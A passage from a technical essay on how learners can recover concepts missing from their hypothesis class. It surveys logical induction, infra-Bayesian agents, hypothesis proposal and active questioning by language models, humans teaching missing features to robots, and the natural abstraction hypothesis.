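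Under the definition, a learner that should report ambiguity is correct to answer "yes or no" only if the true hypothesis allows both labels. If it gives that answer on 010 because it can't decide between the rules "b" and "a and b", and "a and b" is true, it has made an underconfidence mistake. Asking a person can settle which hypothesis is true, but if that hypothesis allows both labels, the person's answer doesn't determine the next label for the same input.

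Like Sayedi and colleagues' learner, Kosoy's needs to see the correct label after every answer. Kosoy also assumes realizability, meaning that h\* is in the class and allows every label the learner sees. She leaves the nonrealizable case to future work, and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't apply to it.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, 2016) gives guarantees for a limited reasoner without assuming that any of its hypotheses is true. The reasoner is limited because it doesn't have time to work out everything that follows from what it knows, such as the result of a long computation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and a reasoner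 that gives the statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

The traders play a similar role to partial hypotheses. Suppose every other digit of a long computation is 0. A trader can buy shares in "this digit is 0" for those digits whenever they cost less than 90 cents, and gain at least 10 cents on each. If prices stayed that low, its profits would be unlimited, so prices must eventually rise. The trader needs no information about the remaining digits. In a related approach by Appel and Kosoy, the part of the algorithm that learns from outcomes imitates a prediction market.

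Like the error bound for Solomonoff induction, this guarantee does not rule out a badly wrong prediction at an important moment, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a single wrong price. Correcting the prices also requires outcomes.

### The cost of pessimism

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. With the two slot machines, it always chooses the second, even if the first keeps paying more. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that an adversary could be luring the agent. But if the first machine always wins 70% of the time and the second 40%, the agent gives up an average of 0.3 wins per round forever. It can't learn from these results because it has only one hypothesis. With a class of narrower hypotheses, it would have a reason to switch, but only if one of them is true.

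Another test of the infra-Bayesian agent used machines that won 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In safe worlds there were no other payoffs, but in risky worlds the player sometimes lost 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agent started with one. The table gives each agent's median regret relative to an agent that knows which world it is in.

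| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for risky | Infra-Bayesian regret | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong, and far worse when most worlds were safe. A regret of 39.6 in a safe world amounts to choosing the worse machine 99 times. The Bayesian agent's class included risky worlds, with a prior of 1%, so this experiment tests protection against a bad prior and doesn't show what happens when the true world is missing from the class. A designer could make the infra-Bayesian agent less pessimistic by giving it probabilities for the two kinds of world, but it would then depend on those probabilities being reasonable.

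Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a √T bound for the reinforcement learning problem they study. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next.

### Partial claims about what a person meant

These methods are hardest to apply when the goal itself is unknown. Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. The post *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning* points out that an agent learning human values starts out very uncertain about this reward function, which it needs to decide which outcome is worst. Letting Murphy choose the goal too may not help. If the possible goals include a goal and its exact opposite, the maximin rule favours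 actions that score zero on both, which could mean doing nothing useful.

A designer could instead reward the agent for the person's approval, which the agent can observe. Partial hypotheses would then be claims about what she will approve of. These could be true without describing her completely, but they would describe her verdicts, including the ones that are systematically mistaken.

Someone also has to find partial claims that are both true and informative. In Soares's example, where a system might build animatronic puppets that proclaim happiness, the claim "nothing without a brain is a happy person" would rule out the puppets but leave open whether a sedated person counts as happy, so the system could ask about that. But the designer can include this claim only if the system can represent brains and somebody has thought to mention them. Vaguer claims are more likely to be true but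 leave more questions for a human to answer.

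## Language models as a source of hypotheses

A hypothesis written by hand, such as the claim that rules out Soares's puppets, helps only if a designer thinks of it. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can generate hypotheses while the learner is running. Its training text covers much of what people have written about, so it might generate the concept a person has in mind even if the designer never considered it. In principle, the hypothesis class then includes everything that words or code can express, but the effective class includes only what the model generates, which can be much smaller.

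### Propose, filter, ask and replace

A full version of this kind of learner repeats these steps:

1. Give the language model the labelled examples and ask it for rules that could explain them, in words, in code or in both.
2. Turn each rule into a program, run it on the examples, and discard it if it gets one wrong.
3. Weight the remaining rules. The weight is usually a prior that favours short or natural descriptions, multiplied by the probability of the examples under the rule.
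4. Pick an input whose label should separate the rules, and ask the person for it.
5. Remove the rules that the answer contradicts, ask the model for replacements that fit all the labels so far, and return to step 2.

Unlike a learner with a fixed class, this learner can add hypotheses as well as eliminate them. In the five-rule example, four labels eliminated every rule except b. If a language model then proposed "a and b", which fits the same labels, the two rules would disagree on 010 and 011, so the learner would ask the question it previously missed.

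In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) built an early version that didn't choose its own questions. He used it to model how people play the Number Game, where players see a few numbers from a hidden concept and judge which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. Researchers had usually given their models a hand-built hypothesis class for this game. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that contains arithmetic rules, such as "even numbers" and "primes", and all 5,050 intervals between 1 and 100. After Ellis tuned his learner's prior on human data, it matched people's judgements closely with only 50 to 100 proposals.

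The weights in this game follow the size principle. If the examples are drawn at random from the concept, each example is more probable under a concept with fewer members. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the weight of "powers of two" (seven numbers) therefore rises by a factor of (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, relative to "even numbers" (50 numbers).

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) applied the method to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. GPT-4 wrote 64 descriptions for each puzzle, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each of those. It then had three chances to repair programs that failed on the examples. This solved 30 of 100 puzzles, compared with 17 when GPT-4 predicted the answer directly.

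Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, sent a language model's best rule back to the model with the examples the rule got wrong, and asked for a better one. This generally improved the results, but the model tended to patch its rules with special cases. For example, it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2". A rule with enough patches can fit every label and still be nothing like the intended concept. When the model's first idea was entirely wrong, it often failed to find the right rule.

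More recent versions handle revision differently. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a revision that fits the latest examples better always replaces the old rule, while one that makes them half as probable replaces it half the time. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, show the language model all the current hypotheses when they ask it for new ones. Like people, their learner tends to settle on "numbers around 30" after seeing 30, 31 and 33, and sticks with it even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. Reproducing this weakness is a success for a model of human thinking, but a learner built to work out what somebody meant should avoid it.

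### Questions that split the candidates

Language models rarely ask for clarification unless told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it was ambiguous. When they had to answer such a question, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

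Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, make the model compare possible solutions before it asks. In their version of Twenty Questions, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far and writes five possible questions. It then works out how each question would apply to each animal, and the system asks the one with the highest score,

−Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

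where pₖ is the share of animals that would get answer k. A question that splits the animals 10 to 10 scores 1 bit, and one that splits them 18 to 2 scores 0.47. If all 20 would get the same answer, the score is zero.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this method on 15 animals, with ten questions per game and five runs for each animal. It identified the right animal more reliably than letting the model choose a question directly. Weighting the 20 animals by the probabilities the model gave them worked significantly worse than weighting them equally.

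The method depends on varied candidates. Asking for "diverse and representative" animals raised the average score of a fixed set of 330 questions from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten candidates, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that the solutions compatible with the instructions include the ones the user wants, but a sample of 20 may not include them. If all 20 animals are mammals, "is it a mammal?" scores zero, so the system has no basis for choosing it, even if the other player is thinking of a squid. But the system draws new animals after every answer, so a later question could still bring up sea creatures.

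A second test used 48 programming tasks, with programs as the candidates and test cases as the questions. For some questions, the user confirmed or rejected a result. For others, the user was given an input and said what the program should output. After four questions, choosing by score again produced more accurate programs, although the advantage shrank for more capable models. When the right program may be missing, asking for an output is safer because one answer can rule out every candidate, as with learners that predict numbers.

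### When informative questions backfire

Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, tested the whole loop on the Number Game, using the numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the rules as short Python programs. The learner could ask about up to 50 numbers, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing them:

- The informative policy picks the number with the highest expected information gain, calculated from the current rules and their weights.
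- The positive-test policy picks a number that the leading rule says is in the concept.
- The random policy picks any number that the learner has not asked about yet.

The table gives the number of questions before the learner settled on a rule. A dash means it did not settle on one within 50 questions.

| Hidden rule | Random | Positive test | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
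| Squares | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | – | 8 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | – | 31 |
| Digits sum to less than 8 | – | – | 43 |
| One less than a prime | – | – | – |
| Twice a square, minus 2 | – | – | – |

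Informative questions were best or tied for best on all the compound rules in the middle of the table. Positive tests did badly on those rules. If the hidden rule is "multiples of 3 or 7" and the leading rule is "multiples of 3", the learner asks only about multiples of 3, so every answer is yes and it never asks about 7.

Informative questions were the slowest on the four simplest rules. Chari and Pattanaik attribute this to what they call a support mismatch. An informative question eliminates many rules at once, so the learner needs replacements that fit an unusual set of labels. The model often produces programs that are invalid or far too specific, and the learner takes a long time to recover. They argue that positive tests avoid this by keeping the data within the range where the model produces sensible programs, so people's habit of testing cases they expect to be positive may be reasonable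 for anyone who can think of only a limited number of hypotheses.

The support mismatch is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper describes the failed proposals but doesn't count them. It also doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so gaps of two or three questions could be chance. Random questions also did at least as well as positive tests on every simple rule, although they aren't chosen to stay close to familiar cases.

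One published run suggests another cause. The hidden rule was "multiples of 4", and the informative policy chose 64 and then 32 as queries. Both answers were yes, and the learner's probability for "powers of 2" rose to nearly 1. The learner weights rules by the size principle, so each yes multiplied the odds of "powers of 2" (seven numbers) over "multiples of 4" (26 numbers) by about 3.7. But the size principle assumes that examples are drawn at random from the concept. Here the learner chose the numbers itself, and both numbers fit both rules, so the answers should not have favoured either rule.

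The learner reported a confidence of 1.00 in "powers of 2" for three questions in a row. With so much weight on one rule, no question looked informative, so its choice of 36, which exposed the mistake, may have been luck. Chari and Pattanaik say that a run ends when the leading rule reaches 95% confidence. That condition would have stopped this run with a rule that is wrong on 23 of the 101 numbers. The run continued, so the stopping condition behind the counts may also have required the right answer, which a learner in real use could not check.

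### Why better questions cannot supply a missing concept

No policy for choosing questions found the rules "one less than a prime" or "twice a square, minus 2". An answer can only reweight rules the model has already proposed, and Chari and Pattanaik conclude that choosing better questions can't make up for a model that almost never proposes the right one.

Asking the model for more proposals can still miss a rare concept, just as random audits can miss rare errors. If the intended concept appears once in 10,000 proposals on average, a thousand proposals have only about a 10% chance of including it.

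Questions can help indirectly, because the new labels may make the model more likely to propose the right rule. But this works only if the labels reveal the pattern. Only seven numbers up to 100 are twice a square minus 2 (0, 6, 16, 30, 48, 70 and 96), so 50 random questions would find three or four of them on average. The learner would need to find more, or the model would need to infer an unusual formula from those few.

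*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the bottleneck, from more successful experiments. Its learner asks a language model for k programs and keeps the one that does best on held-back labelled examples. The model only needs to write one good program in k attempts. On a parity problem that depends on three bits, the accuracy of ordinary network training fell to about 50% as the inputs grew longer, while the language model wrote a program that worked at any length. If none of the k programs is good, they will all do badly on the held-back examples, which reveals the failure.

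### Do the proposals cover what people mean?

Hand-built hypothesis classes can miss concepts that people find easy. Ellis compared his learner with a system that built rules from 28 logical primitives, which a researcher chose for a task about coloured shapes. The system took about a billion search steps and considered around 45,000 distinct concepts. Ellis then added two new concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen people and Ellis's learner learned them within a few rounds, but the hand-built system could not represent either.

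Piriyakulkij and colleagues found further evidence that language models propose the kinds of rules people think of. They used 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Their learner, which considered five proposals from a language model at a time, predicted which rules people would find hard much better than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs in a custom language.

The early ARC results were less favourable. For 51 of the 100 puzzles, none of GPT-4's 64 descriptions was correct. Wang and colleagues' automatic pipeline solved 30 of the puzzles, while a system with a hand-built language solved 43 of them. But experts had designed that language for these puzzles, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

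In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured coverage directly, using problems small enough to list every hypothesis that fits the data. In one, the model is given the effects of disturbing one variable at a time and proposes diagrams of which variables affect which. When 160 diagrams fitted the data and each model made 160 proposals, every proposal was valid, but so many were repeats that GPT-5 found only 71% of the diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and Grok-4 58%.

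These percentages don't show that whole regions of the set of diagrams were out of the models' reach. Drawing 160 times at random from the 160 diagrams, with every diagram equally likely each time, would find only about 63% of them. The models were still inefficient, because they had a record of their earlier proposals and could have avoided repeating them.

A problem about logical formulas gives stronger evidence of a blind spot. At the hardest level, the best model recovered 48% of the valid formulas. In a separate comparison, none of the seven models found any valid formula with more than three operators, although GPT-5 found 61% of the simpler ones. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each length separately, Grok-4 found 17% of the complex ones, but three of the models still found none. Tripling the number of proposals didn't reliably help. The formulas had two yes/no inputs,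 which allow only 16 different functions. The test exaggerates the problem for a learner that cares only about labels, because two formulas can count as different even if they always give the same answer.

A model may be able to propose a concept even if it rarely does. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that the models could write varied poems but usually didn't, though unusual requests brought out much more variety. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B for two interpretations of a request to show "all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots". It gave the same interpretation in two different wordings. When they inserted a meaningless placeholder before "pilots", the model gave both readings, one with all the pilots and one with only the Spanish-speaking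 ones. A learner that asks questions to settle disagreements between interpretations would have found nothing to ask about in the original pair.

On this evidence, I expect language models to cover common, easily worded intentions better than most hand-built classes do. They are less dependable when a person wants something unusual, which is also when a question would be most useful. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their learner can't acquire concepts the language model doesn't already understand, and that it assumes the concept has a clear definition in English. They mention that "chair" is famously hard to define. A person may be able to help by naming the missing feature.

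### A sentence needs an interpreter

Even when the right sentence is on the list, the learner may not have the right hypothesis. A hypothesis has to give an answer for every input, and a sentence does that only once something interprets it. Qiu and colleagues define an interpreter as a function that turns text into a rule for labelling inputs, and they point out that two interpreters can turn the same text into different rules.

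Suppose a learner's three candidates for the tank photographs are "contains a tank", "shows an armoured vehicle with a gun" and "has military hardware in it". The same image model applies all three, and it recognizes tanks partly by bright sunlight. When a tank appears in dim light, all three give "no". The learner has false unanimity even though its list looks varied and includes the correct description.

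Researchers have repeatedly found that models state rules better than they apply them. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 inferred grammars for a small artificial language. More than 80% of the tasks were fully correct when a conventional parser applied these grammars, but almost none were when GPT-4 applied them itself. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 human-written descriptions of ARC puzzles. It solved 45% of the puzzles when it turned the descriptions into programs, and 19% when it followed them directly.

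Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. An interpreter also has to decide whether an example fits a concept, and when the models did this for concepts they had just defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

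Those models are no longer current, but work from 2026 finds a smaller version of the same gap. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), models that received only the rules they needed got between 74% and 90% of the answers exactly right, and irrelevant rules lowered their accuracy. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which used text games with hidden rules, the correlation between stating the rules well and playing efficiently was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, a simple procedure for checking whether every number in a list is positive. The instructions helped with short lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew.

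Code removes much of this problem, because Python runs a program the same way every time. Translating words into code can still fail, as it did for 16 of the 49 ARC puzzles where Wang and colleagues had a correct description from GPT-4. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) argues that putting a pattern into words can also lose small but critical details, and that repeated rewriting loses more. To check "contains a tank", a program would have to call an image model, so the result would again depend on an interpreter.

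Showing the person the list of sentences doesn't solve this either. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that a good definition from a human is convincing because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and anyone who can define a concept can usually apply it. A person who reads "contains a tank" will probably assume that the learner applies those words as she would. To find out whether it does, she has to check its answers on particular photographs, including ones where all the candidates agree.

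A designer could also have several different models interpret each sentence, and treat each sentence-model pair as a separate hypothesis. The learner would then ask about the dim tank if one of the models recognized it. The learner would ask more questions this way, and the method fails if all the models have learned the same shortcut.

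## Letting the person supply the missing concept

Yes/no labels can only help a learner choose among the rules it already has. In the five-rule example, enough labels would eliminate all five rules, but the learner still wouldn't know what to replace them with. If it asked the person what she was looking for, she could answer "both a and b", and the learner could add that rule to its class. She also wouldn't have to label the remaining four inputs.

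A person can also demonstrate the missing concept instead of describing it. Either way, she has to know what is missing, and the learner has to turn what she provides into a rule it can apply.

### "None of these"

The smallest change to a multiple-choice question is to add an option that rejects all the others. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes a robot whose language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and a statistical procedure removes the choices to which the model assigns low probability. If more than one choice remains, the robot asks a person for help. If the model assigns high probability to a single wrong step, the robot doesn't ask, so the extra option doesn't help.

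Without a "none of these" option, a person has to pick the least bad answer, and the learner treats her choice as evidence of what she wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which responses were open to a person. This error is easy to detect if she gives a response outside the set the robot assumed, but she can't do that on a screen with only two buttons. A "none of these" button lets her reject both answers, but like the catch-all hypothesis, it doesn't show what to add to the hypothesis set.

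### Teaching a feature by hand

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets a person supply the feature that a robot is missing. When the robot's confidence estimate shows that its existing features can't explain her push, it asks her to teach it a new one. To teach "distance from the laptop", she holds the robot's arm above the laptop and then moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. This movement is called a feature trace.

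The new feature, φ, is a number that should start near 1 and fall towards 0 along the trace. The robot trains a small neural network to compute φ, using this model for any two states s and s′ on a trace:

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Every pair of states on a trace gives the network one comparison. Ten traces of 39 states, about the average length in the experiments, provide 7,410 comparisons. The robot gets another 90 by assuming that all the traces start at the same feature value and all end at the same value. It then adds φ to its list of features and uses the original push to work out how much weight φ should have.

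Bobu and colleagues tested feature traces on a real robot arm that lacked one relevant feature. They compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole reward function from demonstrations. Feature traces led to more accurate rewards at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more data points.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts. Rewards built from their features also did better than those learned from expert demonstrations. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so they never had to work out what the robot was missing. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected a robot probably knows what she was correcting. This is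 plausible for a feature like distance from a laptop, but they concede that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

A trace can be ambiguous, just as labels can. If the person always moves the arm from the laptop towards a window, the network could learn "distance from the window" instead. Bobu and colleagues suggest training several networks and requesting more traces where the networks disagree, but they could all make the same mistake. No trace could teach the robot to avoid wet paint, because the robot's only input was 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and nearby objects.

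*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching a task from scratch. The person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them.

### Interviews by a language model

Many preferences are more practical to express in words than by moving a robot's arm. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. They call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). In different versions, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes/no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. After five minutes, it used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

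Participants could write as much as they liked, even in reply to a yes/no question. When GPT-4 asked whether to limit the length of email addresses, one participant specified 128 characters for each half. Another said it was acceptable to steal bread from a large company to feed a family, but that doing it to get back at the company would be a problem. A yes or no would not have conveyed either condition. GPT-4 could presumably represent both already, so the answers brought them into its effective hypothesis class.

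In experiments with 388 participants, the interviews helped GPT-4 predict people's answers overall, but for email addresses only the version that used borderline cases made a significant difference. Interviews gave better final predictions than a paragraph written by the participant in six of ten comparisons. The yes/no version did better than the paragraph on all three subjects, although its advantage on stealing bread could be chance. Since participants could elaborate in every version, the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from GPT-4's questions and how much from what people added.

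A person may also be unable to answer a question until she learns more about the subject. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. For each feature, participants could answer immediately or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show whether the preferences would last.

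Saracay and colleagues also built a test with simulated shoppers who at first know only some of their preferences. The shoppers discover others when a language model asks about them, shows an example or explains a feature, depending on the type of preference. None of the five models tested got shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of shoppers ended up with the right one after five turns of conversation. The model searched well enough but did too little to help shoppers work out what they wanted.

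### Features named by a language model

In ALGAE, a system that Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, the person only demonstrates the task. The system then looks for missing features as follows:

1. It learns a reward function from the demonstrations using its current features, and calculates the best path under that function.
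2. It gives GPT-4o this path and the person's path, and asks for one new feature that explains the difference.
3. It asks GPT-4o for code that computes the feature, and adds the feature to its list.
4. It learns the reward function again. If the new best path is still too far from the person's, it returns to step 2.

Peng and colleagues scored paths from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In three simple mazes, ALGAE scored at least 0.99 after the researchers moved the goal. On a simulated arm carrying coffee, it scored between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on which feature was missing. They also had GPT-4o propose features and weights without comparing any paths. Its proposals did about as well as ALGAE when the missing feature was distance from a person (0.67 against 0.66), but clearly worse for the other three features.

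However, these experiments gave ALGAE help that it wouldn't have in practice. In step 4, it checked whether two paths were close enough by comparing them on the true list of relevant features, which already included the missing concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the person wants.

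### Asking about neglected features

In two robot studies from 2026, the robot asked about gaps in what a person had taught it. In both studies, the relevant feature was already on the robot's list.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug. She always keeps the mug upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot measures how much each feature varies across her demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. It then tells her which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

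Twelve people tested this idea by guiding a real robot arm. Each tried three conditions: no guidance, watching the robot's current behaviour, and an explanation that named the neglected feature. They gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance from a person and distance from a laptop. Explanations raised the reward score by an average of 0.021, where 1 is the full range from worst to best. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after participants watched the robot.

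Most of this advantage came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it could assume that the person was focusing on the named feature and weight the new demonstrations accordingly. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanations also affected what participants paid attention to. Those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it was getting wrong.

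A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with questions that ask the person to choose between two paths. The robot starts with a prior that keeps what the robot learned about well-taught features, is uninformative about neglected ones, and gives almost no weight to those that a language model labels irrelevant. The most informative questions are then about the neglected features. In simulation, this prior improved the reward score by 13% after five questions, compared with the standard method.

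Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two simulated coffee-carrying tasks. They did this with and without the new prior, and with and without an explanation of which feature to focus on. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, though one was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

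In both user studies, the researchers told participants all four objectives and gave the robot a feature for each one. They also told the robot which feature the earlier teaching had neglected. The studies show that questions can help a robot correct the weight of a known feature, but they don't test whether a person can supply a missing one. The robot also couldn't detect a missing feature by measuring how much that feature varies, because it would have no way to compute the feature.

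A missing concept could even mislead the second method. Suppose a person chooses a path because it is quieter, but the robot has no feature for noise. After an explanation, the robot assumes she considered only the neglected features, so it will attribute her choice to one of them.

### What people leave out

People often fail to mention things that matter to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list their objectives in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average, but had listed only 6.0 of these themselves. Seventy-one percent had left out at least one of their own top five, and 10% had left out the most important one. Some of the extra objectives may not have mattered much,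 since ticking a box is easy, but that doesn't explain why students ranked others so highly.

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49% said their thinking had been too narrow, 36% said it had been too shallow, and only 6% said they couldn't put their objectives into words. In further experiments, people listed more objectives, with no drop in quality, when the researchers gave them category names or warned them that important objectives were missing. A learner could use the same prompts, and a language model could suggest the categories.

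The learner could also restate what it has understood and ask the person to confirm it, but the person might accept a wrong version. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of these swaps. They had little personal stake in the text and couldn't see the two responses side by side again, so people may be better at checking a statement of their own goals. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

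Asking a person about specific examples can expose errors that restating their rule would miss. One participant in the GATE experiments wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". If GPT-4 had repeated the written rule and asked for confirmation, this person might well have agreed.

### When to ask

Even someone who could name the missing concept immediately can't help if the learner never asks. Bobu and colleagues' robot won't request a new feature if an existing one happens to explain the push, and the five-rule learner has no questions left to ask once only rule b remains.

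GATE avoids this problem because it asks questions for a fixed time, however confident the model is. A designer could similarly schedule open questions alongside random audits. If an audit of 010 contradicted rule b, the learner could ask the person why, and she could explain that a is missing.

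## Whether trained models already represent human concepts

A person has to supply a concept only if the learner lacks it. Large image and language models may pick up concepts such as "tank" or "happy person" from the pictures and text they are trained on. If this kind of learning leads different learners to the concepts people use, the intended concept is likely to be available even though nobody supplied it.

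The evidence for this idea supports four claims that are easy to run together:

- **Models resemble each other.** Separately trained models organize the same inputs in similar ways.
- **Models resemble people.** They treat the same things as similar that people do.
- **The concept is readable.** A simple rule can recover it from the model's internal activity.
- **The learner prefers the concept.** When a few examples fit several concepts, the learner generalizes with the one the person meant.

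A learner that has seen tanks only in sunshine would classify a tank in dim light correctly only if it prefers the right concept. The other three claims could all be true of a learner that misclassifies that tank.

### Natural abstractions

In his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to expect shared concepts. In one of his examples, a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon erases almost all information about each ball's starting position and speed, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Similarly, a gear contains countless atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation.

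The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes from such cases. It is the claim that a short summary of most physical systems captures everything about them that affects distant things, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

People have nearly identical brains and still develop different concepts, which is a difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by picturing how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island, which may not exist, for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble with bird's-eye maps.

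A reply in the same discussion accepts that different minds use different abstractions, but argues that the possible abstractions are well separated. On this view, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but two people who have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it. This would help explain how people learn a word from a handful of examples. It would also make a learner's job much easier, because the intended concept would have no near-identical alternatives. But some useful concepts seem to be nearly identical. "Tank" and "tracked vehicle with a gun" agree on nearly every photograph but differ on self-propelled artillery.

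### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concept must also be available to another. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models make identical predictions, but they may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent has to account for everything that links X₁ to X₂. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

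- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent, because it can be determined from either part and the remaining details of the two parts are unrelated. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls, but it can't be determined from either roll alone, so it fails the redundancy condition.

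If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob's latent must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Alice's latent because each observation determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation determines her latent.

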